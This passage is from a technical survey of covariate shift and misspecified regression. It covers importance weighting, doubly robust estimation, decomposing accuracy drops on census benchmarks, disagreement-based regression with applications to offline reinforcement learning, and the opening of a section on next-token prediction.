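with sample averages in place of the expectations. Since $E_T[r]=E_S[w\,r]$, this expression equals $\tfrac12E_S[(r-w)^2]$ minus a term that does not involve $r$. Minimising it therefore brings $r$ as close as possible to the true ratio, even though the analyst never observes that ratio at any point.

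Huang and colleagues' method, kernel mean matching, chooses a weight for each source example so that the weighted source averages of many functions of the input match their target averages. It may have beaten the true ratio on the cubic because weights fitted to the actual samples can correct for some of the difference between a sample of 100 inputs and its distribution. If the largest ratio is $B$, their bound on the mismatch between the averages behaves as though the source sample had $n/B^2$ examples, so it is looser when the shift is large. In 23 further comparisons on benchmark datasets with deliberately biased training samples, the method always beat unweighted training and was the most accurate in 13. Some of those biases depended on the label, which violates covariate shift, so the theory of weighting cannot fully explain the gains.

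A simpler estimate uses nearest neighbours. Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift*, match each target input to the closest source input. A source example's weight is $n$ times the share of target inputs matched to it. They prove that these weights minimise the Wasserstein distance between the weighted source sample and the target sample, which measures how far one distribution's mass must move to match the other. Under their conditions, the error of a weighted average falls as $1/\sqrt n$ without any model of the ratio. One condition is that the average squared distance from a target input to the nearest source input shrinks faster than $1/n$, which normally holds only when inputs are one-dimensional.

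### Errors in the estimated ratio

If the estimated ratio converges to the wrong function, a misspecified fit will converge to the best line for the wrong target distribution. Suppose the analyst in the schooling example used weights of $3x^2$ instead of $2x$. The fit would converge to $1.33x-0.4$, which is too steep. Its excess risk would be $1/900$, half that of using no weights, and more data would not remove it. A correctly specified model would avoid this error because any positive weights lead to the same line.

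Even a consistent estimate of the ratio can make the weighted fit converge more slowly. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2023), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, point out that flexible estimates of the ratio converge more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, and that the weighted risk can converge just as slowly. If the error falls as $n^{-1/3}$, for example, halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four.

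Their remedy adds a flexible estimate $\hat f$ of the regression function. With $m$ unlabelled target inputs $x'_j$, they choose the line $g$ that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat w(x_i)\Big[(y_i-g(x_i))^2-(\hat f(x_i)-g(x_i))^2\Big]+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\hat f(x'_j)-g(x'_j)\big)^2.$$

The last sum fits the line to the flexible method's predictions at the target inputs, much as in Urner's two-stage approach to classification. The first sum uses the source outcomes to correct errors in those predictions.

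The method is doubly robust: it converges to the right line if either estimate is consistent. If $\hat w$ is the true ratio, the two terms containing $\hat f$ have the same average and cancel, which leaves the target risk. If $\hat f$ is the true regression function, the bracket averages to the noise variance at each $x$ whatever line the analyst tries, so wrong weights cannot affect the choice of line. When both estimates are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. If each error falls as $n^{-0.3}$, the product falls as $n^{-0.6}$, which is fast enough not to slow the convergence of the fit. To avoid overfitting, the analyst computes $\hat f$ and $\hat w$ on one half of the data, uses them on the other half, and then repeats the procedure with the halves swapped.

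The double robustness argument allows the line to be misspecified, but Kato and colleagues' theorem on the size of the sampling error assumes that the line is correct. In that case the analyst could use ordinary least squares, which is at least as precise when the noise has constant variance. If incomes did follow a straight line, the theorem's formula would give a sampling error of $2.4s^2/n$ in the second town, the same as for full weighting, compared with $2s^2/n$ for the unweighted fit.

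### Testing for misspecification by comparing the fits

If the model is correct, the weighted and unweighted fits converge as the sample grows, so a test like the one White proposed in 1980 can indicate whether weighting is needed. White took up misspecified nonlinear regression in 1981. In 1983, DuMouchel and Duncan described a simple version of the test for survey data, in which the analyst adds the weight and its product with each input to the regression, then tests whether the added terms improve the fit.

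In the schooling example the weight is $2x$, so its product with schooling is $2x^2$, and the test checks whether the relation is curved. As the sample grows, the difference between the weighted and unweighted slopes approaches 0.2. If the line were correct, the variance of this difference would be the weighted slope's variance, $19.2s^2/n$, minus the unweighted slope's, $12s^2/n$, which is $7.2s^2/n$. The analyst therefore needs about $690s^2$ records for an even chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

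But full weighting already predicts better beyond $180s^2$. Between these two sample sizes, an analyst who weights only after a significant test will usually keep the unweighted fit, even though it predicts worse. The test checks for evidence that the model is misspecified, but weighting improves prediction when the bias it removes exceeds the noise it adds. The bias can exceed that noise and still be too small for the test to detect.

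After a significant result, the analyst could either keep the line and fit it with weights, or add the squared term, which would make the model correct and the weights unnecessary.

### Averaging over several exponents

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a method that combines fits from several exponents instead of choosing one. It fits a weighted line for each exponent on a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and averages the fitted coefficients. Each line's share in the average is non-negative, and the shares add to 1.

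The shares minimise a criterion with two terms. The first is the average squared difference, over the target inputs, between the combined line and the fully weighted line. The fully weighted line is used here because it is a noisy but nearly unbiased estimate of the best line. The second term is an estimate of the noise the two lines have in common, multiplied by a penalty factor. This term shifts the combined line towards fits with weaker weights. The penalty factor can be 2, which makes the criterion a nearly unbiased estimate of the error, or a number that grows with the sample size, such as $\log n$.

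When the model is misspecified, the ratio of the method's error to that of the best possible average of the same candidates converges to 1. When the model is correct, the shares concentrate on exponents near 0, provided the penalty factor keeps growing, so this guarantee doesn't cover a fixed factor of 2. Both guarantees require a bounded density ratio and a sufficiently accurate estimate of it.

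The guarantee for misspecified models is limited because both errors in that ratio include the misfit that no line can remove, which is $1/300$ in the schooling example. The theorem therefore implies that the excess risk vanishes, but not that it vanishes quickly. Full weighting would meet the same standard for a fixed curve, so the case for averaging rests mainly on its performance in small samples.

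In simulations with six inputs, the true relation included two cubic terms and a product of two inputs, which the linear model left out. The source samples had 50 to 200 examples. Even under the milder of the two shifts, the effective sample size was only about a seventh of the actual size, so 200 examples gave an effective size of about 29 for fitting seven coefficients. As the crossover calculation predicts, ordinary least squares did well when the sample was small and the noise high, and heavier weights did better as the noise fell. The averaging method with a factor of $\log n$ stayed competitive throughout.

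They also predicted birth weight in the United States from the mother's characteristics and details of the pregnancy. The labelled records came from 2016 and the target was births in 2024. The table shows how much each method's error exceeded that of the best method in each repetition, averaged over repetitions, in thousandths of a square kilogram.

| Method | 50 records | 100 records | 150 records | 200 records |
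|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, factor $\log n$ | 10.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Exponent from weighted cross-validation | 11.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Unweighted | 11.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Full weights | 14.2 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Averaging had the lowest error at every sample size, and full weighting was always worse than no weighting. Capping the weights at their 90th percentile barely helped, reducing the figure for 50 records by less than 0.1. By 200 records, all the methods in the table were within 0.0005 square kilograms of one another, so the choice between them made little practical difference.

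## Census income data: does the regression function stay the same?

Importance weighting works in the schooling example because workers with the same schooling earn the same on average in both towns. US census data often violate this assumption. When a model trained to predict income in one state does much worse in another, most of the drop in accuracy usually comes from a change in how income depends on the recorded inputs.

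### An unrecorded variable

Suppose income is $y=x+z$, where $x$ is schooling and $z$ is 1 for union members and 0 for everyone else. Membership is independent of schooling, and the survey does not record it. In the first town 20% of workers are members, and in the second 60% are, so

$$E_S[y\mid x]=x+0.2,\qquad E_T[y\mid x]=x+0.6.$$

Mean income is 0.4 higher at every level of schooling, even though schooling and membership affect a worker's income the same way in both towns.

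Weighting by schooling cannot fix this. The weight $w(x)$ is the same for every record at a given level of schooling, so members still make up 20% of the weighted records at that level. With any positive weights, the fitted line converges to $x+0.2$. Its excess risk in the second town is $0.4^2=0.16$, and more records from the first town will not reduce it.

Recording membership would restore covariate shift, as recording both inputs did in Shalizi's simulation. The analyst could add membership to the model, or keep schooling as the only input and weight by membership. With weighting, members would get a weight of $0.6/0.2=3$ and everyone else $0.4/0.8=0.5$. Members would make up 60% of the weighted records at each level of schooling, and the line would converge to $x+0.6$. Weighting requires membership records from the first town but only the overall membership rate from the second, if membership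 is independent of schooling there too.

### Splitting a drop in performance

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a method for dividing a model's loss of performance between changed inputs and a changed relation. Let $\ell_S(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ when outcomes follow the source relation, and $\ell_T(x)$ its expected loss there when they follow the target relation. These can only be compared at inputs that occur in both domains. The method therefore introduces a distribution that is concentrated on such inputs:

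$$p_C(x)\propto\frac{p_S(x)\,p_T(x)}{p_S(x)+p_T(x)}.$$

With $E_C$ for an average over this common distribution, the change in risk is

$$R_T(f)-R_S(f)=\underbrace{E_C[\ell_S]-E_S[\ell_S]}_{\text{inputs, source to common}}+\underbrace{E_C[\ell_T-\ell_S]}_{\text{relation}}+\underbrace{E_T[\ell_T]-E_C[\ell_T]}_{\text{inputs, common to target}}.$$

The equation is exact because the intermediate averages cancel. The relation term compares losses on the same inputs, so it is zero under covariate shift, where only the input distribution changes. The source-to-common term is large if the inputs that the domains share are harder for the model than typical source inputs. The common-to-target term is large if the model does badly on inputs that are common in the target but rare or absent in the source.

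The estimate takes four steps:

1. Average the model's loss on labelled source examples that it was not trained on, and on labelled target examples.
2. Pool the inputs from both domains and train a classifier to estimate $\pi(x)$, the probability that an input came from the target.
3. Weight each source example by $\pi(x)$ and each target example by $1-\pi(x)$, with a correction if the two samples differ in size. Both samples now imitate the common distribution.
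4. Average the losses again with these weights, and subtract to get the three terms.

The classifier in step 2 needs no outcome labels. The source-to-common term needs source labels and unlabelled target inputs. The other two terms need target labels because they involve the model's losses in the target, which generally can't be determined from unlabelled inputs, as the threshold example showed. The labelled target sample only has to be large enough to evaluate a model, so it can be much smaller than the sample needed to train one.

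Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts whose causes they knew. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia and deliberately left out education level, which is higher in Maryland. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The relation term accounted for 6.3 points of the drop, and the two input terms accounted for 0.8 and 1.4 points, with standard errors of about one point or less. Retraining on West Virginia data with education level included raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

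In another test, they trained the model only on people aged 25 or under and evaluated it on the general population. The common-to-target term was 17.2 points, and the relation term was zero to within sampling error. Here the remedy was to collect data on older people.

When the domains share few inputs, the relation term describes only a small part of the target. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that the usual measures of a changed relation are ill-defined when some inputs occur in only one domain. It proposes alternative measures of covariate and concept shift that analysts can estimate from finite samples.

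The result also depends on which variables count as inputs. Cai and colleagues applied the decomposition to satellite images, using a neural network's learned features as inputs instead of raw pixels. With ordinary training, accuracy fell by 7.4 points between domains, all because the distribution of the features changed. A domain-adaptation method that trains the features to have similar distributions in both domains reduced that part of the drop to 1.7 points. But the part due to a change in the relation between features and label rose from zero to 5.3 points, so the total drop was still 7.0. The method may have discarded information relevant to the label, which would have the same effect as leaving a variable out of a survey.

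### The WhyShift benchmark

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used this decomposition to build WhyShift, a benchmark of shifts in tabular data. Its main task is to predict from nine census variables whether a person's income is at least $50,000. The 2018 data for this task cover 1.6 million working people over 16 in the 50 states and Puerto Rico. Other tasks predict whether people have moved house or have public health insurance, whether a taxi ride lasts over 30 minutes, and whether a road accident causes a long delay.

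The benchmark compares 22 methods, including logistic regression, neural networks, several kinds of tree ensemble, and methods designed for robustness, unbalanced data or fairness. Each was trained with up to 200 settings, for more than 86,000 trained configurations in total. Liu and colleagues used XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, to decompose the drops. The last column of the table shows how well a model's source accuracy predicts its target accuracy across all the trained configurations.

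| Outcome | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from changed relation | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride length | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
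| Public insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | California, younger to older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers constructed the shift in the last row by drawing 80% of the source from younger people and 80% of the target from older people in the same state. They did this because few of the natural shifts came mainly from changes in the inputs.

Liu and colleagues chose these rows to illustrate different kinds of shift, so the full set of pairs is better evidence of how common each kind is. The seven settings allow 169 source-target pairs. In 87% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the changed relation explained over half of the drop, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%. For income, they trained models in California, Connecticut, Massachusetts and South Dakota and tested each on the 50 other domains. Accuracy fell by more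 than 5 points in 69 of these 200 pairs, and the changed relation was the main cause in 67 of those 69.

The pattern does not hold for every task. For accident severity with Florida or Minnesota as the source, changed inputs were the main cause in 13 of the 18 pairs with drops above 5 points. They were also the main cause in all four comparisons of public insurance between years with drops that large. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations change often in tabular data because datasets leave out relevant variables, such as local economic conditions. They expect this to be less common for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to label it.

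### Accuracy drops and excess risk

Excess risk compares a model with the best one available for the target, so it differs from a drop in accuracy. In Puerto Rico, 89.4% of the people in the dataset earned less than $50,000, so a model that predicted "below $50,000" for everyone would be right 89.4% of the time. The XGBoost model trained in California was right 71.4% of the time in Puerto Rico, down from 81.7% in California. Its excess error was at least 18 points, much more than the 10.3-point drop, because income is easier to predict in Puerto Rico. None of the 22 methods trained in California averaged more than 73.6% accuracy in Puerto Rico.

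The opposite happened in the age experiment, where logistic regression fell from 92.4% to 81.5% and XGBoost from 92.6% to 81.6%. If the restricted form of logistic regression had caused the drop, XGBoost should have lost much less. More likely, older people's incomes are harder to predict, in which case no model could have avoided most of the drop.

The relation term can also include losses that no predictor could avoid. In the union example, the line $x+0.2$ has an average squared error of 0.16 in the first town and 0.40 in the second. The error is the same at every level of schooling, so the relation term is the whole increase, 0.24. Adding 0.4 to every prediction in the second town would remove 0.16 of that increase. The remaining 0.08 is extra noise, because a worker's union membership is harder to guess when 60% of workers belong than when 20% do.

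The decomposition can also miss a harmful covariate shift. The line fitted to $x^2$ had the same error in both towns, so there was no drop to explain, but its excess risk in the second town was $1/450$.

### Changed relation or misspecified class

We cannot tell whether the relation has changed or the model class is misspecified just by fitting a line in each domain. The best lines differ in the original schooling example, where mean income follows $x^2$ in both towns, and also in the union example, where the relation has changed.

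The analyst can tell these cases apart by fitting a flexible model to labelled data from each domain and comparing the two models' predictions at the same inputs. With enough data, both models approach $x^2$ in the original example, while in the union example their predictions differ by 0.4 at every level of schooling.

| Comparison | Misspecified line, changed inputs | Correct line, changed relation |
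|---|---|---|
| Best lines for source and target | Differ | Differ |
| Flexible fits at the same inputs | Agree | Differ |
| Source line after weighting by $w(x)$ | Reaches the best line for the target | Stays at the source relation |

The earlier tests for misspecification compare weighted and unweighted fits on source data. They cannot show whether the regression function is different in the target, because source data contain no information about that.

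A restricted model can help if the analyst first weights both samples to the common distribution. Under covariate shift, the weighted samples have the same input distribution and the same regression function, so even a misspecified linear fit converges to the same line in both. For the curve $x^2$, the slope of that line would be 1.14 in each town. A persistent difference between the fitted lines would show that the regression function had changed. Matching lines would be weaker evidence that it had not, since two different curves can have the same best line.

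Liu and colleagues used the flexible version to investigate the drop in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico. They fitted one XGBoost model to each domain, weighted both to the common distribution, and used a small decision tree to describe where the predictions differed most. The largest differences were among college-educated people in occupations such as management, finance and education. The researchers therefore suspected that English proficiency mattered, and added it as an input from the census records. The drop then shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

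Liu and colleagues suggest that income depends on the inputs in roughly the same way in California and Puerto Rico once the inputs include English proficiency. The smaller drop in accuracy is good evidence that the variable was relevant, but it doesn't establish that the relation is the same. The model with English proficiency was right 79.7% of the time in Puerto Rico, still almost 10 points below the constant prediction. The relation may still have differed, or the California data may have included too few people like those in Puerto Rico. Adding English proficiency also didn't significantly improve accuracy in South Dakota, where it had fallen by 9.9 points and the changed relation accounted for 65% of the drop.

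With few target labels, two flexible fits can differ because of sampling error alone. When Liu and colleagues had only 100 to 300 labelled examples from Puerto Rico, they found that XGBoost easily overfitted them and used a random forest instead. To estimate how large a difference to expect by chance, an analyst can draw two random samples of the same sizes from the source and repeat the comparison. The target sample also has to represent the target population. Dockès and colleagues warn that independently collected health datasets can share a recruitment bias, for example if severely ill patients are hard to recruit everywhere. Fits to two such datasets could agree even though the relation differs in the population that doctors will treat.

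In an example from Cai and colleagues, the evidence points to misspecification. They trained an employment model on a sample with too many people aged 25 or under, then tested it on the general population. The relation term was only 0.3 points, with a standard error of about one point. Reweighting the training data raised accuracy on the target from 69% to 80%. The model was a forest of trees at most two splits deep, so fitting the younger majority probably made it less accurate for older people.

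A more flexible model does not protect against a change in the relation itself. XGBoost's accuracy in predicting who had moved house fell from 80.0% in Mississippi to 71.2% in Hawaii, while logistic regression's stayed at 76.9%. XGBoost may have learned details of the relation that held only in Mississippi.

### Using a few labels from the target

If the relation has changed, even a few labelled target examples can be valuable. Suppose the analyst in the union example knows that the gap between the towns is the same at every level of schooling. The analyst can then estimate the gap by averaging the source line's errors on 32 labelled workers from the second town. Correcting the line by this estimate reduces the expected excess risk from 0.16 to $0.24/32=0.0075$. If the gap could vary with schooling, the analyst would need more labels.

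Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tried this approach on a larger scale. They considered every ordered pair of the 51 domains for three census tasks, 7,650 pairs in all. They wrote each person's record as text, converted the text into a list of numbers with a language model, and trained a small neural network on these numbers. They then adjusted the network using 32 labelled examples from the target.

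For public insurance, the adjustment raised performance by an average of 1.2 points across all 2,550 pairs and 5.4 points in the worst 500. The gains were larger where the relation had changed more. Zeng and colleagues also looked at the pairs where the best method won by more than one point. With the adjustment, their method came first in 86% of these pairs for income, 86% for moving house and 56% for public insurance. Without it, their method came first in 85%, 78% and 45%. For income, the text representation alone therefore accounted for nearly all of the advantage. Even the unadjusted version used 32 labelled target examples to choose its settings.

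Training on many states at once does not remove the difficulty either. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) predicts the logarithm of income in the same 2018 census data, training on about 40 domains and testing on the rest. Its method, which adapts the choice of inputs to each new domain, improved on methods with a fixed choice, but the gains were small compared with the variation between groups of test states.

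### Random differences between populations

Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, cite several recent studies in which populations still differed substantially after researchers adjusted for the recorded inputs. In some of these studies, the remaining differences had no consistent direction. Jin and Rothenhäusler therefore model the target as the result of two changes to the source. The first is an ordinary covariate shift, and the second makes many small groups of people slightly more or less common at random. Because these groups are defined by both inputs and outcomes, the second change alters the relation between inputs and outcomes as well as the distribution of inputs.

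In the absence of a systematic shift, the difference between the source and target sample averages of any quantity $g(x,y)$ has a variance of about

$$\left(\frac1{n_S}+\frac1{n_T}+\delta^2\right)\mathrm{Var}_S\big(g(x,y)\big),$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the sample sizes and $\delta^2$ measures the strength of the random changes. If $\delta^2$ is 0.001, mean income in the two populations differs by about as much as an average over 1,000 randomly chosen workers would differ from the average for everyone. Collecting more records reduces only the other two terms.

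Importance weighting is inefficient here because it adjusts for random differences in the inputs as if they were systematic, which makes the estimate noisier. It also doesn't correct for changes in the relation between inputs and outcome. Jin and Rothenhäusler instead weight only for the systematic part of the input differences and pool the input data from both populations to reduce the effect of the random part. On three real datasets, including census data with Oregon as the target, their estimates of the target's average outcome had lower error than those from standard weighting methods, and their uncertainty intervals contained the correct value more often.

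The method doesn't need outcomes from the target because, under the model, the same $\delta^2$ applies to inputs and outcomes, and an analyst can estimate it from the inputs alone. The method would underestimate the uncertainty if the relation between inputs and outcomes varied more between populations than the inputs did.

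## Regression when the target distribution is unknown

Importance weighting requires inputs from the target distribution, which an analyst may not have. For example, a company might train a model to predict income before it knows which towns will use it. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy study this problem in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that source and target share the regression function $f^*$ and that the density ratio is at most $C$. Within these limits, the target can be any distribution, even one an adversary picks after seeing the fitted predictor.

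The class may be misspecified, but it must contain some predictor $\bar f$ that is nearly right at every input:

$$|\bar f(x)-f^*(x)|\le e\quad\text{for all }x.$$

Here a predictor's error means its misfit, excluding noise. The target error of $\bar f$ is at most $e^2$ whatever the target distribution is, but the analyst doesn't know which member of the class is $\bar f$ and has only source data to find it.

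### Two predictors with the same source error

ERM can fail at this even when it has only two predictors to choose from. Let the source inputs be spread evenly over 0 to 1, and let every outcome be a fair coin flip, so that $f^*(x)=1/2$ everywhere. The target inputs all lie in the lowest $1/C$ of the range. The "spread" predictor is too high by $e$ at every input. The "concentrated" predictor is too high by $e\sqrt C$ in the lowest $1/C$ of the range and exactly right elsewhere. Its source error is

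$$\frac1C\,\big(e\sqrt C\big)^2=e^2,$$

the same as for the spread predictor. On the target, though, the spread predictor still has an error of $e^2$, while the concentrated one has an error of $Ce^2$.

With $e=0.05$ and $C=100$, the concentrated predictor is off by 0.5 on 1% of source inputs. Both predictors have a source error of 0.0025, but the concentrated predictor's target error is 0.25, compared with 0.0025 for the other. If the concentrated predictor is off by 0.49 instead of 0.5, its source error falls to 0.0024, so ERM with unlimited data selects it. The analyst then predicts 0.99 for a coin flip at every target input, although another predictor in the class gives 0.55.

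Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification. With unlimited data, the amplification factor is at most $C$. ERM can choose $\bar f$, so its source error is at most $e^2$, and its target error is at most $C$ times that, as for the threshold classifier.

For a finite class and outcomes between $-1$ and 1, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, ERM has

$$\text{target error}\le C\left(3e^2+\frac{56\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{3n}\right),$$

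where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of predictors in the class. In the two-predictor example, with $\delta=0.05$, the statistical term is about $6{,}900/n$, or 0.007 for a million examples. The misspecification term is 0.75 for any sample size. (The extra factor of 3 comes from the finite-sample argument and disappears in the limit.)

Even the statistical term can be too pessimistic. In *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023) study well-specified predictors that add a function of a simple feature to a function of a complex one. Suppose the density ratio is at most 100 for the two features together but at most 2 for the complex feature alone. The usual argument bounds the target error by 100 times the source error. If the simple part accounts for only 1% of the source error, their bound is 6 times the source error. The trained predictor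 estimates the simple part accurately, so a large shift there adds little error.

The size of the amplification also depends on the model class. In the schooling example, where mean income is $x^2$, the line $x-1/8$ is never off by more than $1/8$, so $e^2=0.0156$. The ERM line, $x-1/6$, is never off by more than $1/6$, so its error on any target is at most 0.0278, only 1.8 times $e^2$, however large $C$ is. A straight line isn't flexible enough to be exact over most of the range and far off in one small part of it. A more flexible class can be, but Amortila and colleagues leave open how often this happens in practice.

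### Why the error has to be small everywhere

Assuming that some predictor in the class has a small average error on the source is not enough to avoid the amplification. If the class contained only the concentrated predictor, the assumption would hold with a source error of 0.0025, but any method confined to the class would have to return that predictor, whose target error is 0.25.

When the error of $\bar f$ is small everywhere, the class contains a better predictor, and ERM fails because it selects a worse one. The assumption also keeps the regression counterpart of the joint error $\lambda$ below $2e^2$ for every target.

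Some obvious alternatives to ERM do not solve the problem. One is to let the method average the two predictors. In the example, an equal mixture then has the lowest source error. Its target error is $\tfrac14(\sqrt C+1)^2e^2$, or about 0.076, which is lower than 0.25 but still grows with $C$.

Another approach is to minimise the largest deviation from any observed outcome instead of the average squared deviation. This may work when the noise has a suitable form, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. If outcomes are 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, the correct prediction of $1/4$ has a largest deviation of $3/4$. A prediction of $1/2$ has a largest deviation of $1/2$, so the method would choose $1/2$ even with unlimited data.

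### Disagreement-based regression

The concentrated predictor wins under ERM because it is slightly more accurate on 99% of source inputs. Disagreement-based regression removes this advantage by comparing two predictors only where their predictions differ by at least a threshold $\tau$. The filter is

$$W_{f,g}(x)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }|f(x)-g(x)|\ge\tau,\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the method returns

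$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\,\max_{g\in\mathcal F}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nW_{f,g}(x_i)\Big[(y_i-f(x_i))^2-(y_i-g(x_i))^2\Big].$$

The inner maximum gives each candidate $f$ a score, which is the largest margin by which any rival $g$ beats it on the inputs where the two disagree. The method picks the candidate with the lowest score.

Let $\tau=3e=0.15$ in the example. The two predictions differ by only 0.05 on 99% of source inputs, so the filter discards those inputs. On the other 1%, the predictions differ by 0.44, and the concentrated predictor's squared error is larger by $0.240-0.0025=0.2375$. Its score is therefore $0.01\times0.2375\approx0.0024$. The spread predictor's score is zero, so the method selects it with enough data.

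The general proof has three steps:

1. If $f$ and $\bar f$ differ by at least $2e$ at some input, then $f$ is at least $e$ away from $f^*$ there, because $\bar f$ is within $e$ of it. So no rival beats $\bar f$ in expectation on the inputs where they disagree.
2. With $\tau\ge3e$, the variance of each filtered comparison with $\bar f$ is at most 12 times its mean. Sampling error therefore changes the scores by an amount of order $\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/n$, instead of the larger $1/\sqrt n$.
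3. The selected $\hat f$ has a score no higher than that of $\bar f$, which is nearly zero. Since $\bar f$ is one of its rivals, $\hat f$ can lose to $\bar f$ only by a tiny margin.

If $\hat f$ is at least $4e$ away from $f^*$ at some input, it differs from $\bar f$ there by at least $3e$, so the filter keeps the input. The squared error of $\hat f$ at that input exceeds that of $\bar f$ by at least $15e^2$. The third step implies that such inputs must be rare in the source. In the example, with $\delta=0.05$, the bound on their share drops below 1% at about 620,000 source examples. From that sample size on, the bound rules out the concentrated predictor.

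On the target, errors smaller than $4e$ contribute at most $16e^2$. For the remaining inputs, the part of the squared error above $e^2$ is never negative, so the shift multiplies its average by at most $C$. Adding these up gives

$$\text{target error}\le17e^2+O\!\left(\frac{C\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

$C$ now multiplies only the term that tends to zero with more data. In the example, the guarantee tends to 0.0425, while ERM's actual error is almost 0.25.

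The guarantee improves on ERM's limit of $Ce^2$ only when $C$ is greater than 17. Even then, ERM's error may be well below its bound. For lines fitted to $x^2$, $17e^2$ is 0.27, about ten times the ERM line's largest possible error on any target. Amortila and colleagues can reduce the constant from 17 to 10 by setting $\tau=2e$, but the statistical term then shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. They do not know the best possible constant, but they show how to choose $\tau$ from the data when $e$ is unknown.

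A more serious limitation is that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the method. The filter switches on and off as the predictors change, so the objective is neither smooth nor convex. An analyst with a short list of candidates can compare every pair, but a grid of 100 slopes and 100 intercepts already gives about 50 million pairs of lines.

Li, Han and Jun (2026), in *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression*, study a related problem without covariate shift, where error is the average absolute distance from $f^*$. Their method also compares pairs of predictors, by checking whether the outcomes tend to lie on the same side of one predictor's predictions as the other's predictions do. Its error is at most three times the smallest error in the class, plus a sampling term, and they prove that no method that must choose a predictor from the class can guarantee a factor smaller than three.

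ERM with squared loss has no such constant. Suppose one predictor is off by 1 on 1% of inputs and exact elsewhere, while another is off by 0.05 everywhere. The average absolute errors are 0.01 and 0.05, but the average squared errors are 0.01 and 0.0025, so ERM picks the predictor with five times the absolute error. Squared loss favours the predictor whose error is spread out here, whereas it favoured the one whose error was concentrated in the covariate shift example. In both cases, the error minimised in training differs from the error the analyst wants to minimise.

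### Offline reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the target distribution is usually unknown because a policy (a rule for choosing actions) affects which inputs it will receive. In the offline version, the learner gets a fixed log of states, actions, rewards and next states, and must find a good policy without trying any out. The states that the final policy will visit cannot be known before that policy is chosen. A related problem arises for a reward model when training changes the policy that it scores.

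Many offline methods work by estimating a value function, $f(s,a)$, which predicts the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. A discount factor $\gamma$, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. This is a regression in which the outcome for each logged step is

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}f(s',a'),$$

the immediate reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. The correct value function equals the average of its own outcomes at every state and action. Amortila and colleagues take an existing method that looks for such a function and add the disagreement filter to it.

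The class may again be misspecified by up to $e$. Some member must come within $e$ of its own average outcomes everywhere. And for every $f$ in the class, some member must come within $e$ of the average outcomes that $f$ defines. The coverage condition, called concentrability, says that no policy derived from the class visits any combination of state and action more than $C$ times as often as it occurs in the log. The total reward of the learned policy then falls short of the best possible by at most the order of

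$$\frac{e}{1-\gamma}+\frac1{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Without the filter, the misspecification term in the standard guarantee is $e\sqrt C/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $e=0.01$, $C=100$, and each reward is between 0 and 1, so the total cannot exceed 10. Up to constants, the filter reduces this term from 1 to 0.1.

Concentrability is demanding because the log has to include everything that any of these policies might do. A weaker condition bounds the Bellman transfer coefficient, which compares the errors of functions in the class on a policy's inputs with their errors on the log. For linear functions, the log then needs to cover only the directions in which the features vary and can omit many individual states. Earlier lower bounds imply that an error of order $e$ times the square root of this coefficient is unavoidable under the weaker condition alone.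 Predictions for a state missing from the log depend on the form of the class to extrapolate from the data, which is unreliable when the class is misspecified.

A similar contrast holds in online reinforcement learning, where the learner tries out policies and collects its own data. With the filter, the average loss per episode due to misspecification is of order $e$ times the number of steps. This requires a single distribution that covers the states and actions of all the policies, though the learner needn't know it. Under several weaker conditions, no method can avoid amplification while learning from a reasonable number of episodes.

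### Next-token prediction

A language model also changes its own inputs. In training, it predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding tokens of an existing text. When it generates text, those tokens are its own output, so an early mistake can lead to a prefix unlike any in the training data. Many people have observed that generated text gets worse as it gets longer. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) ask in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* how much of this decline is due to misspecification.

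They measure error over whole sequences by the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D^2=\sum_z\Big(\sqrt{p(z)}-\sqrt{q(z)}\Big)^2,$$

where $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ are the probabilities that the true distribution and the model give to the sequence $z$. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. For any measure of quality between 0 and 1, the model's average is at most $D$ below that of the true distribution.

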